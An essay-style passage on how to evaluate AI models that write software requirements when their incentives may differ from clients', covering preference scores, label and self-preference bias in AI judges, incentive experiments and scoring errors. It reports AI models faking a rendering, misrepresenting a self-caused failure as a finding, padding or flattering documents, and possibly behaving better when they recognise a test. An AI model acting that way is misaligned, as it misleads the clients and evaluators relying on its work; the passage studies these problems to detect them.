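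Language models don't always weigh these costs well. In the game that Mahmud and colleagues ran, GPT-4.1 mini judged the sender's attributes about as accurately as the other receivers. But in the smaller version it spent two to four times as much on checks and ended with a negative average score. Grok 4.1 Fast did better after the researchers told it how often the best receivers had checked each attribute and how much they had spent. In the larger version, its checking costs fell by almost 19% and its judgement was no worse. An AI judge that reads requirements for a client might need similar guidance.

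Penalties allow the owner to check less often. Suppose again that the firm makes 10,000 on the video feature. If the firm only loses the sale when she catches a false story, it risks nothing by trying one, and she has to check every time. If it must also pay 15,000 when caught, a false story stops being profitable once the chance of a check exceeds 10,000/25,000, or 40%. She could pick which stories to check at random after the firm hands in the document. Random checks deter lies but don't prevent honest errors, because an author can't be deterred from an error it doesn't know it is making.

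The owner must also keep to her plan. Once the threat has stopped the firm from lying, each survey looks like a waste of 500, and she will be tempted to skip it. If the firm expects that, it will start adding false stories again. A contract clause requiring the surveys would solve this.

If one clinic catches the firm inventing a need, the firm's other clients are safer too, so each client has a reason to leave the checking to the others. Hila (2026) argues more generally in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that skipping checks on AI can suit each user and still lower the standards they all share.

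More checking can even leave a reader less informed if the companies that sell AI respond to it. In Vaccari's model, authors can show their ability through written work or through something AI can't easily do for them, such as a supervised trial. In one constructed example, 95% of authors are able and there are no trials. The AI company sells to the able authors, who write enough to set themselves apart, so the reader can tell who is able. Then an outside rule requires the reader to offer a trial that provides nine-tenths of the deterrent needed against weak authors. Able authors now need little help with writing, so the company earns more by helping weak authors imitate them. Everyone sends the same work, and the reader can no longer tell who is able. A reader who foresaw this would not choose to pay for such a trial. A trial hard enough to deter weak authors by itself would not have this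 effect.

For requirements, the closest equivalent to a supervised trial may be watching the author at work. The owner could sit in while an analyst or a model interviews her receptionist, and hear whether the interviewer asks who phones on behalf of whom. That would take her an hour, but she wouldn't have to infer from the finished document whether anyone had asked.

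## How to evaluate an AI author whose interests may differ

The owner can check her own document with her receptionist's help. A firm choosing a model, or a developer training one, needs to know how an author performs across many clients. The cheapest method is to ask clients to score documents without telling them who wrote each one. These scores measure approval, but clients can approve of documents that serve them badly.

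### What a preference score records

Suppose the clinic needs online booking, text reminders and accounts for carers, but not video calls. The owner likes the idea of video calls and has never thought about carers. One document lists the three features her clinic needs, and another lists booking, reminders and video calls. The second is closer to what she had in mind, so she scores it higher. If she approves whatever is on the page, she makes no mistakes with the first document and two in four features with the second. If a needed feature counts as 1 and an unneeded one as 0, her loss is 0 with the first document and 0.5 with the one she prefers.

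A developer who trains a model on such scores will unintentionally push it towards the second kind of document. Suppose a clinic needs a scope of 0.6, but its owner has 0.3 in mind. She scores each document out of 10, taking off one point for every 0.1 by which its scope differs from 0.3.

| How far the document moves towards her idea | Scope in the document | Her score | Her loss if she believes it |
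|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.60 | 7.0 | 0 |
| A fifth of the way | 0.54 | 7.6 | 0.0036 |
| Half the way | 0.45 | 8.5 | 0.0225 |
| All the way | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0.0900 |

Training that raises the preference score moves the author down the table. In the last row, the document only repeats the client's idea, so she loses as much as she would without it. If her idea had been right, the most accurate document would have scored best. Preference scores are therefore most misleading for the clients who most need advice.

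Evaluators of other work face the same problem. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a rendering that GPT-5.5 faked. An evaluator could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the write-up might have liked it. With the video story, the owner has no file to open and would have to look for the evidence at the clinic.

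### A client whose needs are known

To measure the reader's loss, the evaluator has to know what the client needs before anyone writes a document. The easiest way to do this is to give a language model a list of needs and have it play the client. In *VagueBench*, the test in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), the simulated user reveals a hidden need only when a question matches it, and reveals each need once. If a question matches several needs, the user reveals them all. Any other question gets a short deflection without hints. For the clinic, the simulated client would mention the carers if asked "Does anyone book on behalf of someone else?" but not if asked "Is there anything else?"

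These rules give every author the same chance, but real clients volunteer some things and forget others. An evaluator should therefore compare the simulated client with real ones, as Jin and colleagues did, and check that it omits what the real clients omitted. People who know the clinic should write the list of needs, since a model may easily guess the contents of a list written by another model.

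If the clinic is real, the evaluator could spend a week there beforehand, listening to phone calls and talking to staff. Alternatively, the evaluator could choose a clinic that has run a booking app for a year and check the usage records to see which features patients use. Someone who hasn't seen those records would then have to play the owner.

The clients should want the product they are judging. Unterbusch and colleagues found that practitioners felt more able to work with requirements that resembled those in their own jobs. Using a model to insert faults such as subjective language and weak verbs into some requirements didn't change how able practitioners felt. These faults may be harmless to people who know the system. The researchers cite an experiment in which passive voice led students to make modelling mistakes, and a company study in which it caused practically no harm.

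An evaluator can use the same technique to plant a larger fault, such as a video story added to the document that half the clients receive. The share of those clients who approve the document measures how often clients miss a false need, whoever wrote the rest of it.

### Separating the author from the label

Readers' scores may depend both on what the author wrote and on who they think wrote it. The evaluator can separate the two by giving human and AI documents to different readers under three labels: "written by a human", "written by AI" and none. Suppose the average scores came out like this:

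| True author | Labelled human | Labelled AI | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 7.6 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| AI | 8.2 | 7.4 | 7.8 |

The AI's documents score 0.6 higher than the human's in every column, which is the effect of the documents themselves. The human label adds 0.8 over the AI label in every row. A study with only the last column would show the effect of the documents but not that of the label. In a study that used only true labels, the scores would be 7.6 for the human and 7.4 for the AI, so the human's documents would seem slightly better. Since a third of the readers get a false label, the evaluator should tell them who really wrote the document before they spend any money.

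*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a design of this kind on ten AI judges. Each model first chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The researchers then paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated almost equally, and labelled each set "your own selection" or "another language model". Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5. Which model had actually chosen a set made almost no difference to its rating.

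Label effects can vary a lot with the material. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o chose the first of two stories 78% of the time when the first was labeled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 62% of the time when the labels were swapped. For explanations of factual questions, the same swap lowered that rate only from 45% to 41%. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that 62% of Gemini 4 Argon's label bias persisted from one document to the next, but only 19% of Claude Sonnet's. An evaluator who tests labels on a single requirements document might therefore measure an effect specific to that document.

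The order in which a judge sees the texts can also affect its choice. GPT-4o chose the first story 70% of the time, averaged over both ways of labelling the stories. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites several studies in which AI judges changed their choice when the answers changed places, and one in which they favoured longer answers. A computer should therefore pick the order at random for each reader. The 2025 comparison didn't do this.

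Both authors should also get the same brief, the same length limit and the same number of questions to the client. The evaluator should hold back the model's document until the analyst's is ready, because an early delivery will reveal who wrote it. Matching these conditions removes some real differences, such as the fact that a client who uses a model gets an answer within a minute, so a smaller second test in which each author works as usual would be worth running.

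### Changing the author's incentive

An evaluator can't identify an author's bias from one document. A long list of features might mean that the clinic needs a lot, that the author misunderstood it, or that the author earns more from a larger app. The evaluator can tell these explanations apart by keeping the clinic the same and changing the author's incentive at random. For example, an analyst's firm might bill by the hour for half the projects and at a fixed price for the rest. An AI model might have a standing instruction to favour modules the firm has already built in half its runs.

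Suppose the requirements a model writes have an average scope of 0.58 without the instruction and 0.66 with it. The difference of 0.08 is the effect of the incentive. A mistake the model makes in both cases, such as assuming that every clinic wants video, cancels out. Requirements can change in important ways without changing the total scope, so the evaluator should also record which stories appear or disappear, whether "could have" becomes "must have", and whether the author leaves out unfavourable evidence such as the phone log.

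Another comparison can show whether the author is strategic. In half of the runs, the author learns that the client usually cuts a fifth from any proposal. An author with a fixed slant writes the same document whether or not it learns this, while a strategic author pads the document to make up for the cut.

### Scoring what the client does

The results that matter for each project are how many real needs the document included, how many false ones it added, and how much the client lost after acting on it.

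In a hypothetical example, the clinic needs 20 of 40 possible features. A short document lists 15 of the needed features and nothing else. A long one lists 17, plus 12 features the clinic doesn't need. The long document covers more of the clinic's needs, 85% compared with 75%. But if the owner approves everything listed, the short document leads to five mistakes and a loss of 5/40, or 0.125. The long one leads to 15 mistakes and a loss of 15/40, or 0.375.

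But the owner may not approve everything. If she crosses out 11 of the 12 extras, her loss with the long document falls to 4/40, or 0.10, making it the better of the two. Crossing out something she doesn't want is easier than thinking of something that's missing. Her loss depends on these decisions, so the evaluator has to record them and can't calculate it from the document alone. Weighting each mistake by its cost would improve the measure, since an unwanted video feature wastes far more than an unwanted colour setting.

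Asking clients for a preference score is still useful. Comparing the scores with the clients' losses would show for which clients, if any, approval can substitute for losses in later tests.

A list of needs can be wrong too, so some projects should continue until patients are using the software. The evaluator should choose these projects at random, because the clients most willing to go ahead may be the ones who got the most flattering documents. After a few months, the evaluator could check the usage records to see how many carers book for relatives and whether anybody makes video calls. A security tester would have to check whether the app protects patient files, because the records wouldn't show that.

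Work with a high average score can still be unusable. Epoch AI grades models by the standards it applies to its own employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* how, in October 2026, each model had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, with about the context a new hire would get. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that a task completed to that level still counts as failed, because Epoch would reject or revise the work. Similarly, a clinic would reject or revise an app that met 65% of its needs but let two patients book the same slot.

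### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose the evaluator also wants to know whether readers can identify the author, and that their true accuracy is 55%. To tell this from guessing, the test needs about

n = ((1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 780

independent judgements. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference when readers are only guessing to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. An accuracy of 60% would be much easier to detect and would take about 195 judgements.

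The 2025 comparison had about 86 usable judgements. Even if they had all been independent, a test of that size could reliably detect only an accuracy of about 65% or higher.

Judgements by the same person are not fully independent, because a reader who is good at spotting AI will tend to be right each time. If each reader judges four documents and the correlation between her answers is 0.1, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3. The test then needs about 1,020 judgements from 255 readers. A similar problem arises when many readers judge the same few documents, so the evaluator also needs plenty of documents.

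Comparing scores takes fewer readers. If scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, about 250 readers per label would be enough to detect a half-point effect. Most of the budget should go to measuring losses, because the owner gains little from knowing who wrote a document if both authors would lead her to the same app.

### AI judges as readers

A language model could replace many of these readers at little cost. The evidence on requirements in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) comes from a test of Llama 2, which agreed moderately with experts about simple requirements and poorly about complex ones. Later results are better. In *DeepQuali* (Trendowicz, Seifert and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o assessed user stories at two small companies, and the experts there largely agreed with its overall ratings and explanations.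 Quattrocchi and colleagues conclude that models can assess stories reliably when given clear criteria. All these models are old, and current ones probably agree with experts more often.

Average agreement can still be misleading. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) recommends reporting it separately for items on which the human experts agreed and items on which they didn't. Suppose three experts decide whether each of 100 stories is acceptable. They are unanimous on 70 and split two to one on 30. A judge that matches the majority on 95% of the first group and 62% of the second has an overall agreement of 85%. The average expert matches the majority on only two-thirds of the split stories, so the judge is nearly as good as an expert on those, and the majority verdict is a weak standard for them.

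Agreement about quality also does not answer the owner's main question. An AI judge given only the document has no more information about the carers than she does. In the proposed test, the judge could have the list of real needs and would only have to decide which stories match it. This is easier, though the judge might still accept vague matches.

An AI author might be most generous to its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answers. Because the comparison holds the answers fixed, a model that writes better answers doesn't look biased for ranking them highly. Removing the scoring criteria didn't weaken the effect. Naming the models reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names isn't much protection.

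Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that AI judges favored their own sets of story ingredients when they didn't know who had chosen them. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. GPT-5.5, for instance, gave its own sets 5.78 and the others 4.92. But other judges also tended to give higher scores to the stronger models' sets. After the researchers adjusted for this and for how strict each judge was, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the preference fell to 0.003 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

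The results may differ because the story ingredients were fixed sentences, so a model judging them had no style of its own to recognise or prefer, while the medical answers were free text. Requirements documents are also free text, even if their templates leave less room for style, so the medical result is probably the better guide.

An evaluator should never rely only on a model's assessment of its own documents. A panel of models from other developers would help, and people should check a random sample of the panel's verdicts. Even a panel may miss the same things as the author. For example, if all the models overlook carers, they will all rate a document that omits carers as complete.

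### A scoring error that nearly produced a false result

Automatic scoring can also fail in simpler ways. For their experiment with the Crawford–Sobel game, Hasani Balyani and colleagues decided in advance that a program would take the first number in each model's message and use a single straight-line fit to turn it into an estimate of the state. This worked when the models simply stated a number such as 0.72.

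The scoring program failed when the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, because the models began to answer in different formats. One message might say "Interval 7" and another might give the range from 0.51 to 0.74. The program read these as 7 and 0.51 and put them on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the cuts of the seven-interval equilibrium to six decimal places in 80% of its messages, but the program scored it as using only two intervals, with an information score of 0.170. After the researchers wrote separate rules for ranges, plain numbers and interval labels, the score was 0.540, close to the equilibrium's 0.529.

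Without the correction, the researchers would have reported that even the strongest models couldn't state the equilibrium when given a hint. Nothing in the scoring program indicated a mistake. The researchers found it by searching the raw messages for intervals and checking whether each one belonged to the equilibrium, without using a fitted model.

They found another error in the formula that counted intervals. Its penalty for extra intervals was so large on this scale that the count could never exceed two, whatever the messages contained. A third method, which converted messages to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, couldn't recover the value of a stated number and made almost fully revealing messages look like babbling.

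A program that scores requirements could make similar mistakes. It might fail to match "book for a relative" with "carer accounts", or count one need twice because two stories mention it. Before using it, the evaluator should run it on documents with known scores: one that lists every need, an empty one, and one full of plausible extras. Someone should also read a sample of documents from every author and incentive. The error in the Crawford–Sobel test appeared only after a new prompt changed the format of the answers.

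### Whether a test predicts real projects

A model's behaviour in a game with stated payoffs may be a poor guide to how it behaves when it writes requirements for a firm. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their game doesn't cover advice from deployed models. Their results also show that ability doesn't predict behaviour. When asked outside the game which action would suit each side best, the reasoning models got both answers right in 41 of 45 cases, but none of them adopted the equilibrium without a hint.

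A high rank on a general measure of ability doesn't guarantee acceptable work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

The proposed evaluation is closer to practice than the game is, because the AI author gets an ordinary brief instead of a payoff formula, and its incentive comes from the kind of instruction a firm might write. The evaluation can also cover the case that the game left out, in which the author benefits from being vague. To test that case, the author would advise a series of clients who learn from earlier projects how to interpret its documents, and it would see what each client approved.

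A model might still behave better with a simulated client than with a real one, especially if it recognises the test. The evaluator can check this by using undercover clients. A clinic whose needs the evaluator has already studied would order a requirements document in the normal way from software firms that use different models and charge in different ways. If the models that padded most in the test also pad most here, the test is useful for choosing between them, even if the amounts differ. If the ranking is quite different, the test is a poor guide to how models treat real clients, and the evaluator can rely only on audits of real projects.

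Until somebody runs that comparison, bad results deserve more weight than good ones. If a model adds a video story because of one line in its instructions, the test has shown that such a line can sway it, and a firm could write the same line. A model that adds nothing may have been tested with an incentive too weak or too obvious to affect it. A good result also applies only to the version and instructions tested, so the evaluator should repeat the test after each update. The evaluator should also keep the lists of hidden needs secret, because a developer who has seen them could train a model to ask about carers without making it better at finding out what the next clinic needs.
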